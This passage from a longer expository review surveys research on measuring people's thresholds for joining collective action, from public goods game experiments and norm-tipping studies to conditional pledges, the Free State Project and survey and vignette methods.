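Two letters disputed the conclusion. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that 74 per cent of participants in the second experiment still gave the wrong answer to the older question. Someone may know that giving zero is best when the others have given 30, yet believe that their own choice can influence the others' contributions. The letter also cites an experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues with 2,042 participants, about 40 per cent of whom failed a question much like Wang's after passing a quiz. In that larger sample, the confused participants had a noticeably different mix of types.

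Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell whether the training reduced confusion. People also kept giving substantial amounts to the computers. Wang and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

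To address possible confusion directly, researchers in Munich gave 45 of 93 students an extra paragraph explaining that contributing nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did. Conditional cooperators made up 66.7 per cent of this group and 60.4 per cent of the students with ordinary instructions. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most conditional cooperation would disappear once people understood the payoffs.

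### Separating four reasons for a rising table

Katuščák and Miklánek tried to measure how much of the response comes from each possible cause. They had 191 students in Prague each fill in four tables, in varying order. In every version, all the group members were human and earned money, so there was no doubt about who benefited. Each student had 10 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.75 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing a token cost the giver a net 0.25 tokens.

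The versions differed in where the numbers in the rows came from. By changing this, the experimenters ruled out one motive after another:

- reciprocity, or returning a kindness that the other members chose to do;
- conformity, or doing what other people do;
- inequality aversion, or not wanting to end up much richer or poorer than the others;
- a remainder that includes confusion and anchoring, the tendency of any number in view to pull an answer towards it.

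| What the number in each row stood for | Motives still possible | Slope | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average that the partners chose to give | All four | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Average that the partners gave, copied from the choices of three outsiders | All but reciprocity | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Average that the partners gave, set at random by a computer | Inequality aversion and the remainder | 0.440 | 52.9% |
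| Average of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | The remainder only | 0.322 | 40.8% |

The slope is the average number of extra tokens that students gave for each extra token in the row. Subtracting each slope from the one above it attributes almost none of the response to reciprocity, about a tenth to conformity and about a quarter to inequality aversion, and leaves the other two thirds as a response to a meaningless number.

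The students might have lost track of which version they were in, so Katuščák and Miklánek ran the first and last versions again with 60 new people each. Each person filled in only one table, after clearer instructions and a quiz. The slope was 0.475 for real contributions and 0.282 for meaningless numbers, so the second was 59 per cent of the first. Among those who answered every quiz question about the table correctly, the slopes were 0.542 and 0.243, or 45 per cent. People who understood the table better responded more to real contributions and less to meaningless numbers, although those who pass a quiz may differ in other ways from those who fail.

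The subtraction assumes that the effects of the four causes add together, which may be wrong. People may ignore a meaningless number when they have a good reason to match, and use it only when they have no other basis for deciding. The last version would then exaggerate how much anchoring matters in the first. The design also can't separate anchoring from confusion. Because contributions helped real people in all four versions, the slopes don't measure any generosity that stays the same whatever the others give.

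If the estimates are roughly right, people care little about why others contribute. The slope was nearly as steep when a random draw set the partners' contributions as when the partners chose them. Such people would respond almost as strongly to a neighbour who pays because the law requires it as to one who pays voluntarily.

### Matching only when it helps the group

In the ordinary game, every contributed token helps the group, so people who match others' contributions fill in the same table whether they understand the game or are confused by it. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, had 148 people in Norwich fill in tables for the ordinary game and for three others in which these two kinds of matcher should behave differently.

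In one of the new games, each extra token a player keeps is worth less than the one before. Keeping k of the 20 tokens earns 1.18k − 0.03k², so an additional token is worth roughly 1.18 − 0.06k. A contributed token still returns 0.40 to its contributor. The two values are equal when k is 13, so a selfish player contributes 7 tokens whatever the others do. Contributing fewer than 7 lowers everyone's earnings, including the contributor's own.

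Suppose the others give 2 tokens on average. Someone who matches blindly gives 2, while someone who understands the game gives 7. If the others give 12, a selfish player still gives 7 and an informed conditional cooperator gives 12. The typical strong conditional cooperator behaved almost exactly like the informed one, giving 7 tokens until the others' average passed 7 and then matching it.

In another of the games, contributions were strategic substitutes, and the most profitable response fell from 9 tokens to 4 as the others' average rose from 0 to 20. The typical strong conditional cooperator at first gave less as the others gave more, then began to match them. Confusion doesn't easily explain this pattern. Only 4 of the 148 people regularly chose amounts that left everyone worse off in all three new games, and 2 of those 4 were strong conditional cooperators.

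Fallucchi and colleagues think these people are following a norm. In their model, a person treats the others' average as the standard and suffers a psychological penalty of ρ × (shortfall)² for giving less. Giving one token too few in the ordinary game saves 0.6 tokens, so anyone with a ρ above 0.6 matches the average exactly. A weaker norm produces a threshold. With a ρ of 0.03, a person gives nothing until the others average 11 tokens, and then gives ten fewer than they do. The typical choices of weak conditional cooperators fit ρ values between 0.015 and 0.03.

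This account conflicts with the Prague results, in which inequality aversion plays the largest role among the genuine motives. Fallucchi and colleagues calculate that inequality aversion could explain exact matching only in people extremely sensitive to it. Even then, it would not make them give 7 tokens when the others gave fewer.

The experiment indicates that most of the strong conditional cooperators, who were 27 per cent of the sample, were not confused. There is much less evidence of this for the weak ones, whose choices in the new games were scattered. Because nobody played with computers, the experiment also cannot rule out that people were following a rule such as "match the others unless it costs everyone money" without caring whether the others benefited.

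The screen may also have prevented some mistakes, because it labelled every token with what it would earn and for whom. Only 2 of the 33 free riders made a positive unconditional contribution in the ordinary game, compared with 14 of 65 in three earlier experiments. The share of strong conditional cooperators was not significantly lower than in those experiments. Clearer payoffs seem to have prevented many accidental contributions, while most of the matching of others' contributions remained.

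### The same person on another occasion

Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012), in *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, compared contribution tables with choices that people made directly. Of their 136 participants, 70.6 per cent were conditional cooperators and 14.7 per cent were free riders. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin criticise the method but accept that comparisons like this often show a reassuring correlation. This suggests that filling in a table does not in itself change people's behaviour very much. However, the correlation does not rule out confusion, because people who misread the payoffs could misread them in both tasks.

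The mix of types in a group is more stable than the types of its individual members. In Prague, 110 of the 191 students were conditional cooperators when their partners had chosen what to give, and 107 were when the partners' contributions came from outsiders' choices. But 14 students had left the category and 11 had entered it, all within a session of about an hour. In *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) also found that the mix of types in their pool of participants hardly changed over five months, while individuals were less consistent.

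People's behaviour is also only partly consistent across games. Those who maximised their own earnings in Fallucchi and colleagues' ordinary game mostly did so in the other three. The amounts people gave unconditionally were more loosely related, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.43 between pairs of games.

A simpler test makes it easier to vary the payoffs. The two-player game in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games* requires three answers per person, compared with 22 for the table and the unconditional contribution together. In a University of Nottingham paper, *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2024) had people play eight versions of this kind of game. Few of the second players cooperated conditionally in all eight, and most changed their strategy between versions. They were less likely to return cooperation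 when betraying the first player would earn them more or cost the first player less. Whether a person is classified as a conditional cooperator or a free rider may therefore depend on the payoffs.

*New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), an earlier University of Oxford press release, quotes Burton-Chellew drawing a similar lesson, that it is more useful to study when and where people cooperate than who does.

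If tables reflect confusion, they may become outdated as people learn. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) controlled whether players could see their own earnings and the others' contributions. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they could see what the others gave. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) found instead that simple learning could not produce the pattern of decline that economists attribute to conditional cooperators.

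Confusion does not necessarily wear off, either. In Ferraro and Vossler's repeated game, people were still giving virtual players about 10 per cent of their money in round 25. Contributions had fallen by then mostly because people copied the virtual players, whose contributions were also falling.

### From the laboratory to a forest

In the best-known test outside the laboratory, *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) measured conditional cooperation among members of 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a shared forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. Conditional cooperators also put more effort into patrolling the forest to catch rule-breakers.

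This is hard to explain if the experiment measured only confusion about an unfamiliar game, since such confusion has no obvious connection to healthier forests. But it is still a correlation between groups, and living in a well-run group may teach people that cooperation is worthwhile, in which case the forest's condition partly shaped the answers. The result also doesn't show how many neighbours had to obey the rules before a given villager would.

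Cotten and colleagues report that Laury and Taylor estimated each participant's altruism from a public goods game, then invited the same people to give money to an urban tree-planting programme. The estimates had little or no relationship to the gifts. This does not contradict the Ethiopian result, because Laury and Taylor measured altruism and not the response to others' contributions, but it suggests that behaviour in these games may not carry over outside the laboratory.

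### Using a table as a forecast

A contribution table predicts fairly well how a group will behave in another laboratory game of the same kind, but only roughly how each member will. Confusion does little harm to these predictions because it will probably affect both games. Forecasters should keep the payoffs the same and avoid classifying anyone from a single table.

Predicting a decision outside the laboratory is much harder. Someone who knows what they would give up by joining will probably respond to others less than their table implies. According to the slopes from Prague, students would give about 5 more of their 10 tokens if the others gave everything rather than nothing. Subtracting the response to meaningless numbers leaves a difference of 1.7 tokens, or 3.0 among those who passed the quiz.

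But joining a large group has practical advantages that the game leaves out, and these would make the real response stronger. Nobody has compared the sizes of the two errors. Until someone does, forecasters can use a contribution table to help identify the people, and perhaps the groups, that are likely to respond to others at all, but they can't reliably use it to work out how many others must take part before a particular person will.

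## Experiments in which people choose to join or stay out

When people can only join or stay out, a researcher doesn't have to choose a cut-off for what counts as taking part, and can also give people a practical reason to wait for others. The drawback is that the payoffs the researcher sets then largely determine people's thresholds.

The simplest designs are binary threshold games, such as those examined in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* (Spiller and Bolle, 2017). Each of n players either contributes or doesn't, and the group gets a shared good only if at least k contribute. If the good is worth more to each player than a contribution costs, someone who cares only about money should contribute when exactly k − 1 others do, because only then does their contribution determine whether the group gets the good. That means joining only when everyone else joins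 if k equals n, and only when nobody else does if k is 1. An experimenter can therefore turn contributions from complements into substitutes by changing only k.

### When a laboratory society drops a harmful norm

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020), 1,020 students in San Diego played a game of this kind in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every round, the computer paired players at random and each chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue, so every group settled on it. Then, one by one, players began to earn more from green, until blue was the worse choice for the whole group. Everyone knew how fast these preferences were changing, so nobody had to wonder whether the others privately preferred blue.

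People kept choosing blue because mismatched partners both paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had made the rarer choice. Let b be the extra money a player earns from green and p the largest possible penalty, and suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the share of the group choosing the other colour. If a share q of the group chooses green, a player who picks green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), which averages p(1 − q)². Picking blue costs pq² on average. Green is therefore the better choice for the current round once

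q ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

Andreoni and colleagues call this value the tipping threshold. Some people will switch sooner because they think their own example will bring the change forward. If a player expects to speed it up by γ rounds, their personal threshold is

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p.

In the baseline version, the tipping threshold was 43 per cent. A player who expected to speed up the change by one round would switch at 36 per cent, and one who expected to speed it up by three rounds would switch at 22 per cent. A negative threshold means the player is willing to go first.

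The model predicts that groups will almost always change when the tipping threshold is below about 35 per cent and almost never when it is much above that, because too few people will then go first. Andreoni and colleagues estimated from their data that γ averaged 1.73 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.91. By these estimates, about 55 per cent of people have a γ above 1.5, which is enough to make them go first at a tipping threshold of 30 per cent. At 43 per cent, going first takes a γ above 6.1, which only about one person in a hundred has, so most groups of 20 contain nobody who will do it.

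Six groups played each version:

| Version | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for mismatching | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Prize for the earliest backers of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
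| Public information about how preferences had shifted in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. It used estimates from the same experiment, but a version fitted to half the conditions also predicted the other half accurately.

In the other five rows, all 30 groups had a tipping threshold of 43 per cent. No baseline group changed at that threshold, but 16 of these groups did, which counts against the idea of a fixed tipping point. The poll told people what the others wanted without altering anyone's payoffs, and Andreoni and colleagues calculate that it raised γ by 345 per cent. A personal threshold in this model therefore includes an expectation of how far one's own switch will move other people, so thresholds measured before and after the poll would have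 differed.

Most of the people who switched first would have earned more if everyone had stuck with blue throughout, even in groups that changed. These people tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conforming. Players who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition, and this kept them on the colour they no longer wanted.

### A group's tipping point is not a person's threshold

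The best-known number from this research is 25 per cent, from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money otherwise. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added a few confederates who always used a different name, to see whether the others would follow.

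The groups came in pairs, one with a committed minority below 25 per cent and one with a minority of 25 to 31 per cent. All five smaller minorities failed, with an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants in their groups using the new name at the end. All five larger minorities won over most of their group. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair, the two minorities differed by a single person.

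The group tips once a quarter of its members have abandoned a convention, but individual participants seem to have waited until a much larger share of those around them had. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the experiment, each person remembers about the last 12 encounters and uses whichever name would have earned the most in them. With two names in circulation, this is the name that more than half of those partners used. Each person's threshold is therefore about a half.

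The gap arises because people meet different partners. When a quarter of the group uses the new name, the chance that at least 7 of a person's last 12 partners used it is about 1.4 per cent, by a simple calculation. The few people who meet that many switch to the new name, which raises the chance for others. By the time 35 per cent use the new name, the chance is about 8 per cent. Below the tipping point, people who switch return to the old name before enough others join them.

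The 25 per cent also includes only people who will never give way. Their threshold is zero because the experimenters paid them to behave that way. The tipping threshold of Andreoni and colleagues is a different quantity because it includes everyone who has switched, for whatever reason. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not a universal value. In their model it rises when people have longer memories, and rises slightly when they are attached to the old convention.

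### Whom to persuade first

Confederates do as the experimenters tell them, but a real campaign has to decide whom to approach and then persuade them. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) address this problem in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*. In an accompanying post, they advise policy makers to avoid targeting the people most amenable to change.

An invented example shows why it can be right. Of 100 people, 50 are amenable and will change once 20 others have, and 50 are resistant and will change once 60 others have. A campaign can permanently win over 30 people.

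| Whom the campaign wins over | Changed at first | Changed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30 amenable people | 30 | 50 |
| 15 of each kind | 30 | 100 |
| 30 resistant people | 30 | 100 |

In the first row, the campaign persuades 30 amenable people who would have followed anyway. The other 20 amenable people join them, but participation stops at 50, below the 60 needed for the resistant half to join. In the last row, the 30 converts are all resistant. All 50 amenable people follow them, which raises participation to 80, and the remaining 20 resistant people then join. The average threshold is 40 in every row, but if all 100 people had that threshold, a campaign of this size would not spread beyond the 30 people it persuaded.

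Resistant people are harder to persuade, however. If the campaign approaches 30 of them and wins over 20, everyone eventually changes, but if it wins over only 19, nobody else does. *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021), a commentary on the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, describes this trade-off between strategies with the largest direct effect on the people they reach and strategies with the largest indirect effect on the people they don't.

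Some populations may have no tipping point. Efferson gives the example of a pandemic in which some people wear masks as a matter of identity and others refuse them for the same reason, so thresholds cluster at two extremes. If the refusers value being different from the wearers, each new wearer makes refusing more attractive to them. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reaches a similar result with a threshold model in which the same intervention can set off a cascade, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on how costly the behaviour is and how preferences are distributed.

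### Turning a threshold into a binding promise

In all these games, people risk moving too early. A conditional pledge removes that risk because it is a promise to act that takes effect only if specified others act or promise too. It also seems to give researchers an easy way to measure thresholds, since people have to write them down.

Reischmann (2015) worked out a simple version in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*. Each of n players can contribute a fixed amount or nothing, and states a number k, which means "I will contribute if at least k of us do, including me." Stating 1 is a promise to contribute regardless, and stating n + 1 is a refusal. A computer then does the following:

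1. It counts the players who stated n or less. If there are n of them, everyone contributes.
2. Otherwise it tries n − 1, then n − 2, and so on.
3. It stops at the highest total K for which at least K players stated K or less. Those players contribute and the others keep their money. If no total works, nobody contributes.

With five players, the results look like this:

| Numbers stated | Who contributes |
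|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | All five |
| 4, 4, 3, 3, 6 | The first four |
| 3, 3, 3, 6, 6 | The first three |
| 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 | Nobody |

The rule selects the highest level of participation that everybody's conditions allow, whereas participation in an ordinary crowd has to build up from zero. In Granovetter's altered crowd, where the riot stopped at one person because a single threshold was missing, all 100 people would join under the rule.

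In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), Reischmann tested the rule on 195 people in Heidelberg. Groups of five stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every member had 10 points to keep or give, and each gift earned each of the five members 6 points. Some groups used the rule, while others simply chose whether to give.

Under these payoffs, a player can gain by not stating the true threshold. A deal between two people earns each of them 12 points, compared with 10 if nobody gives. A selfish player is therefore better off in any deal with at least two contributors than with no deal, so the true threshold in this sense is a total of 2. If all five players honestly state 2, they all contribute and earn 30 points each. But if one of them refuses, the other four are still bound because their threshold is met, and they earn 24 each while the refuser earns 34. Two more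 players can profitably refuse as well, which leaves two contributors with 12 points each and three free riders with 22 each.

If all five had stated 5, anyone who refused would have ended the deal and dropped from 30 points to 10. Once a group has reached a certain total, a prudent player therefore states that total, even if they would settle for fewer partners. Reischmann calls a lower number "exploitable". Before any deal exists, stating 2 is safe, because any deal that satisfies it leaves the player at least as well off as no deal. So the number a player states depends partly on what the group has already achieved, and it gives a researcher an upper limit on the player's threshold. A player who states 5 will accept a deal among five, but might also have accepted one among two.

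The rule got more people to contribute. When everyone knew everyone's payoffs, 93 per cent contributed in the later rounds, compared with 60 per cent in groups without the rule. In the last four rounds, every group using the rule had at least four contributors. In a harder version, each player had a 20 per cent chance of gaining nothing from the project, and nobody knew who those players were. Among the players who did gain, 81 per cent contributed in the later rounds with the rule and 53 per cent without it. In this version, contributions under the rule fell steeply at the very end, because a single player who tried to free ride could make the whole deal fail.

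People played less cautiously than the theory recommends. Well over 90 per cent of their messages were sensible responses to the previous round, but only 41 per cent in the first version and 53 per cent in the second were also safe from exploitation. Some players may have been honest about their thresholds and others careless, but the data cannot show which. A deal can hold even when a few players make unguarded promises. If three players state 5 and two state 1, nobody gains by leaving, because the three who insisted on full participation would then no longer have to contribute. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, report that every stable outcome was efficient, meaning that no other outcome would have made someone better off without making anyone worse off.

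The rule needs an adjustment when people can give any amount. Suppose everyone offers a tenth of their money on condition that the others do too. Anyone who offers more just pays more, and anyone who asks the others for more ends the deal, so the group stays at a tenth. Reischmann's solution lets each player make two offers at once, one to protect the existing deal and one to propose a better one. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) tested this in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* and found that almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient when players knew one another's payoffs.

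### Letting the lowest proposal bind everyone

A different rule does give people a reason to be truthful, though about something else. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, had groups of four negotiate over contributions to a shared project. The players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project. The procedure had four steps:

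1. All four decided at the same time whether to take part in the negotiation.
2. Each participant proposed a minimum contribution for all participants, and could revise it after seeing the others' proposals.
3. The lowest proposal became binding on every participant.
4. Everyone chose how much to contribute. Participants had to give at least the agreed minimum, while those who had stayed out could give anything or nothing.

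Consider a participant who would most like everyone to give 7 units. If the lowest proposal from the others is 4, the minimum will be 4 whether this participant proposes 7 or 10, and proposing 3 would only lower it further. If all the others propose more than 7, proposing 7 produces the result this participant wants. No other proposal ever does better, so participants have no reason to misstate their preferred level. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, describe the rule as strategy-proof for this reason.

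Schmidt and Ockenfels compared it with two alternatives. In one, each participant made an individual commitment. In the other, participants had to agree unanimously on a list of separate contributions for each member. The table gives the results for the 212 people whose agreements were enforceable. Commitments and contributions are percentages of the level that would have been best for the group.

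| What participants negotiated | Took part | Commitments | Actual contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minimum for all | 82% | 73% | 83% |
| Individual commitments | 83% | 40% | 45% |
| A list agreed unanimously | 88% | 33% | 48% |

When all four players took part, the common minimum reached 96 per cent of the best level. Only 43 per cent of negotiations over a list produced an agreement, but those that did reached 87 per cent of the best level. The common minimum also did better than the alternatives when nothing forced people to keep their word, though it gained the most from enforcement.

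A truthful answer under this rule, however, gives a person's preferred contribution, not their participation threshold. The threshold matters in the first step, when players must decide whether to take part without knowing who else will. The rule does not prevent free riding at that step, because someone who stays out still benefits from whatever the participants agree. It is encouraging that 82 per cent took part anyway, but this does not show how many partners each of them needed. Participants did know the number of partners when they made their proposals, so an experimenter could obtain a response schedule by asking the same person for a proposal at each possible number. There would be good reason to think the answers were honest.

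Hofmann and colleagues made the comparison in student clubs that simulate United Nations conferences. At six universities, one committee of ten "countries" negotiated individual emission cuts and another negotiated a single carbon price. The committees with the common price agreed on larger cuts by 2050, and more countries signed. It is hard to attribute the higher participation to the common price alone, because delegates in those committees also knew that a border tax would accompany the carbon price, which gave them a reason to join that the other committees lacked.

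### Twenty thousand promises to move to New Hampshire

In the Heidelberg experiment, a computer collected the points as soon as enough people had promised them, but most conditional pledges outside the laboratory depend on people keeping their word. The Free State Project, which the political scientist Jason Sorens proposed in 2001, is an unusually large test of whether they do. It asked libertarians to promise to move to the same small American state so that together they could influence its politics. The promise would take effect only when 20,000 people had signed, and signers would then have five years to move. In 2003 the early signers voted for New Hampshire.

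The project announced its 20,000th signature in February 2016, when about 1,900 people had moved. By 2022, a year after the five-year deadline, the organisation counted a little over 6,000 movers. That is about 30 per cent of the number who signed, but the share of signers who kept their promise may be lower, since some movers may never have signed.

The 1,900 early movers did not need 20,000 signatures to move. Sorens had chosen that number for everybody, so signing showed only that a person claimed a threshold of 20,000 or less. Roughly 14,000 signers had not moved by 2022, probably because moving house is much harder than signing. Many had also signed years before the target was reached, and their jobs or families may have changed in the meantime.

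But some of them may have had a threshold for arrivals rather than signatures, like the fleet owner who waits for boats to stay in harbour. About 6,000 people arrived, so a libertarian who wanted 20,000 like-minded neighbours could have stayed at home without changing their mind.

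## Surveys that ask people how many others they need

The most direct way to learn someone's threshold is to ask. An interviewer can reach people who would never visit a laboratory and can ask about the decision that interests the researcher, such as joining a strike. The answer is a stated threshold, one reported with nothing at stake. Some researchers ask for a number. Others use a ladder of questions, asking what the person would do at each level of turnout. A third group writes vignettes, short descriptions of an imagined situation, and randomly varies the turnout in them.

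### Asking for a number

Lüdemann (1995), in *Ökologisches Handeln und Schwellenwerte*, reported a German survey of 247 people about what they did with empty glass. Those who usually threw it in the household rubbish were asked what minimum percentage of the others in their town or rural district would have to use the public glass containers for them to do so too. Those who usually used the containers were asked what percentage would have to use them for the respondent to continue.

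| | Usually used the rubbish bin | Usually used a container |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 120 |
| Average stated threshold | 58.8% | 11.3% |
| Answered 0% | 11 people | 63 people |
| Answered 100% | 6 people | nobody |

The averages differ in the direction that Granovetter's model predicts, but the two groups answered different questions, one about starting and the other about stopping. Someone with an established habit may keep it up even when fewer others take part than they would have needed to start. People may also make their answers fit what they already do.

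The 11 people who answered 0 per cent but used the rubbish bin are a bigger problem, because they had said they would use the containers even if nobody else did. Lüdemann offered three explanations. The threshold model may be wrong for recycling. The respondents may have wanted to look environmentally responsible, since even the bin users on average thought the containers were the better choice. Or some may have meant that they would never use a container, and the interviewer wrote down a zero because the questionnaire had no box for "never". The bin users were 43 years old on average, about eight years older than the container users, and frail people may have found the trip too hard.

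That missing box matters a great deal for a forecast, because the 11 people could be either the first to join or the least likely to, depending on what they meant. Lüdemann suggested coding "never" as 100 per cent. If all 11 meant "never", this would raise the bin users' average threshold from 58.8 to about 78 per cent. Even that code is imperfect, because someone with a threshold of 100 per cent would still join once everybody else had.

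*Subjective Expected Utility, Thresholds, and Recycling* (1999), a later paper on the same survey, gives some support for using stated thresholds to rank people. For each way of disposing of glass, it multiplied how likely a person thought each consequence was by how good or bad they thought it would be, then added up the results. People who saw less advantage in recycling should need more others to recycle before they did, and most of the paper's hypotheses of this kind held up. The results do not show that someone who states a threshold of 40 per cent would start recycling at 40 per cent rather than 60.

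### Asking level by level

A ladder avoids the assumption that people become keener as others join. Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025), in *Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative?*, used one with 1,248 households in rural Mozambique, eight in each of 156 communities. A new school meals programme needed money for small purchases such as soap, and volunteers to cook, serve and wash up. Each household received 100 meticais, about $1.55. The interviewer then asked, "If X other households in this community donated, how much would your household donate?" for each X from 0 to 7, in either ascending or descending order, chosen at random. A second ladder asked how many of the ten weekly meal shifts the household would volunteer for.

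Households also said what they would do without knowing what the others had done, and a coin flip decided which answer counted. Because the answers had consequences, they are not stated thresholds in the strict sense, but an interviewer could use the same ladder with nothing at stake. The ladder is also in numbers of participants, whereas the contribution table gives only an average amount.

| How contributions changed as more households joined | Money | Volunteering |
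|---|---|---|
| Fell | 30.1% | 34.5% |
| Fell, then rose | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Rose (conditional cooperators) | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| Stayed the same, above zero | 14.2% | 16.9% |
| Rose, then fell | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| Stayed at zero (free riders) | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| No clear pattern | 12.1% | 13.1% |

Conditional cooperators, the largest group in nearly every laboratory study, were a small minority here. People who gave less as others gave more outnumbered them by more than two to one.

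It makes practical sense for households to volunteer for fewer shifts as others join. Each of the ten shifts needed two or three people, or 20 to 30 places a week. Households that did not know what others would do offered 4.9 shifts on average. Seven other households volunteering at that rate would fill about 34 places, leaving little for an eighth to do, so contributions in this case are substitutes. Since 97 per cent of households volunteered for something without knowing what others would do, most would presumably have answered "none" to an open question about how many others they needed, and their answers would not have shown that their offers shrank as others joined.

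Some of the pattern may be noise. Allen and colleagues classed a household as giving less if the correlation between its eight answers and the number of other households was −0.5 or lower. By a simple calculation, someone answering at random would meet that test about one time in ten, and the opposite test for conditional cooperation equally often. Random answers therefore can't explain why falling contributions were so much more common than rising ones. They could explain many of the households whose contributions fell and then rose, because the rule for that type uses correlations in stretches of as few as three answers. Allen and colleagues also accept that having an interviewer read out the questions one at a time may have affected the results, though they doubt this could explain all of the difference from earlier studies.

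### Varying the turnout in a story

In a factorial survey, researchers describe a situation and vary several of its features at random. One student might read about a small protest over a serious grievance, while another reads about a large protest over a minor one. The researchers then compare how willing people are to join at different levels of turnout, so respondents don't have to work out their own thresholds.

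Such comparisons can show how thresholds are distributed without revealing any individual's threshold. Suppose that 20 per cent of students would join a march of 100 people, 35 per cent would join a march of 500 and 40 per cent would join a march of 1,000. If larger crowds put nobody off, 15 per cent of the students have thresholds between 100 and 500, and 5 per cent have thresholds between 500 and 1,000. The 20, 35 and 40 per cent figures are then points on Granovetter's curve F(x), which a forecaster needs. If larger crowds put some students off, however, the survey shows only the net change. The increase of 5 percentage points between 500 and 1,000 could then mean that 10 per cent joined and 5 per cent dropped out.

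*Under What Conditions are Students Willing to Protest?* reports a factorial survey of a random sample of undergraduates. Students were more willing to protest when more people were taking part, but each increase in turnout had a smaller effect than the one before. They also thought protests with higher turnout were more likely to succeed, and the expected chance of success accounted for much of the effect that the circumstances described in the survey had on their willingness to join. The lower chance of success at a small protest is one of the practical reasons for waiting that laboratory public goods games leave out.

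The chance of success is probably not the only reason a protest's size affects people's willingness to join. *Affect, Efficacy, and Protest Intentions* (Robbins, Pfaff and Matsueda, 2025) used a factorial survey of 880 undergraduates to study both anger and the belief that protest can achieve something. The size of the protest affected both, and both affected students' intentions to protest. A person's threshold for protesting may depend partly on how angry a crowd makes them, which a questionnaire filled in alone may capture poorly.

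Vignettes can also vary who is asking. Jöst and Lust (2025), in *Local context and mobilization in poor communities*, analysed the answers of 14,117 poor people in 631 communities in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia. According to an earlier version of the research, *Leadership, Community Ties, and Participation of the Poor*, the requests were to contribute to an education fund or a burial fund, or to vote for an endorsed candidate. People responded more to local figures than to distant ones, even when the local figures held no formal position, and the difference was greater where social ties were dense. Jöst and Lust found that people responded because they wanted to cooperate with others and feared punishment by the community, not because they feared the person asking.

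These results suggest that survey questions should specify who the others are, because the same person could give quite different thresholds for "half the people in your village" and "half the people in your country". The results do not show how many neighbours had to contribute before a respondent would.

### Bicchieri's test for conditional preferences

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses vignettes to find out whether a common practice depends on expectations about others. Most people in one village may bury their dead in a certain way because they believe it is right, and would continue if everyone else stopped, while people in another village may do so only because everyone else does. Watching the funerals would not show an observer which reason applies.

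Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. A practice is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense if people prefer to follow it on condition that they expect enough of the people who matter to them to follow it, and enough of those people to think one ought to.

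Researchers use a story to test whether people's behaviour depends on what they expect, because asking about expectations alone does not show this. Respondents read about someone like themselves who has moved to a new community, and then say what this person would do. The researchers vary whether most or few people there follow the practice, and whether most or few approve of it. The following answers are invented.

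| In the new community | Practice A | Practice B | Practice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most follow it and most approve | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Most follow it but few approve | 88% | 85% | 45% |
| Few follow it but most approve | 89% | 30% | 40% |
| Few follow it and few approve | 87% | 25% | 15% |

The percentages are the share of respondents who think the newcomer would follow the practice. Practice A hardly depends on other people, Practice B depends on what others do, and Practice C depends on both what others do and what they think. Researchers have used this approach to study finishing high school, claiming welfare benefits and hitting someone who shows disrespect.

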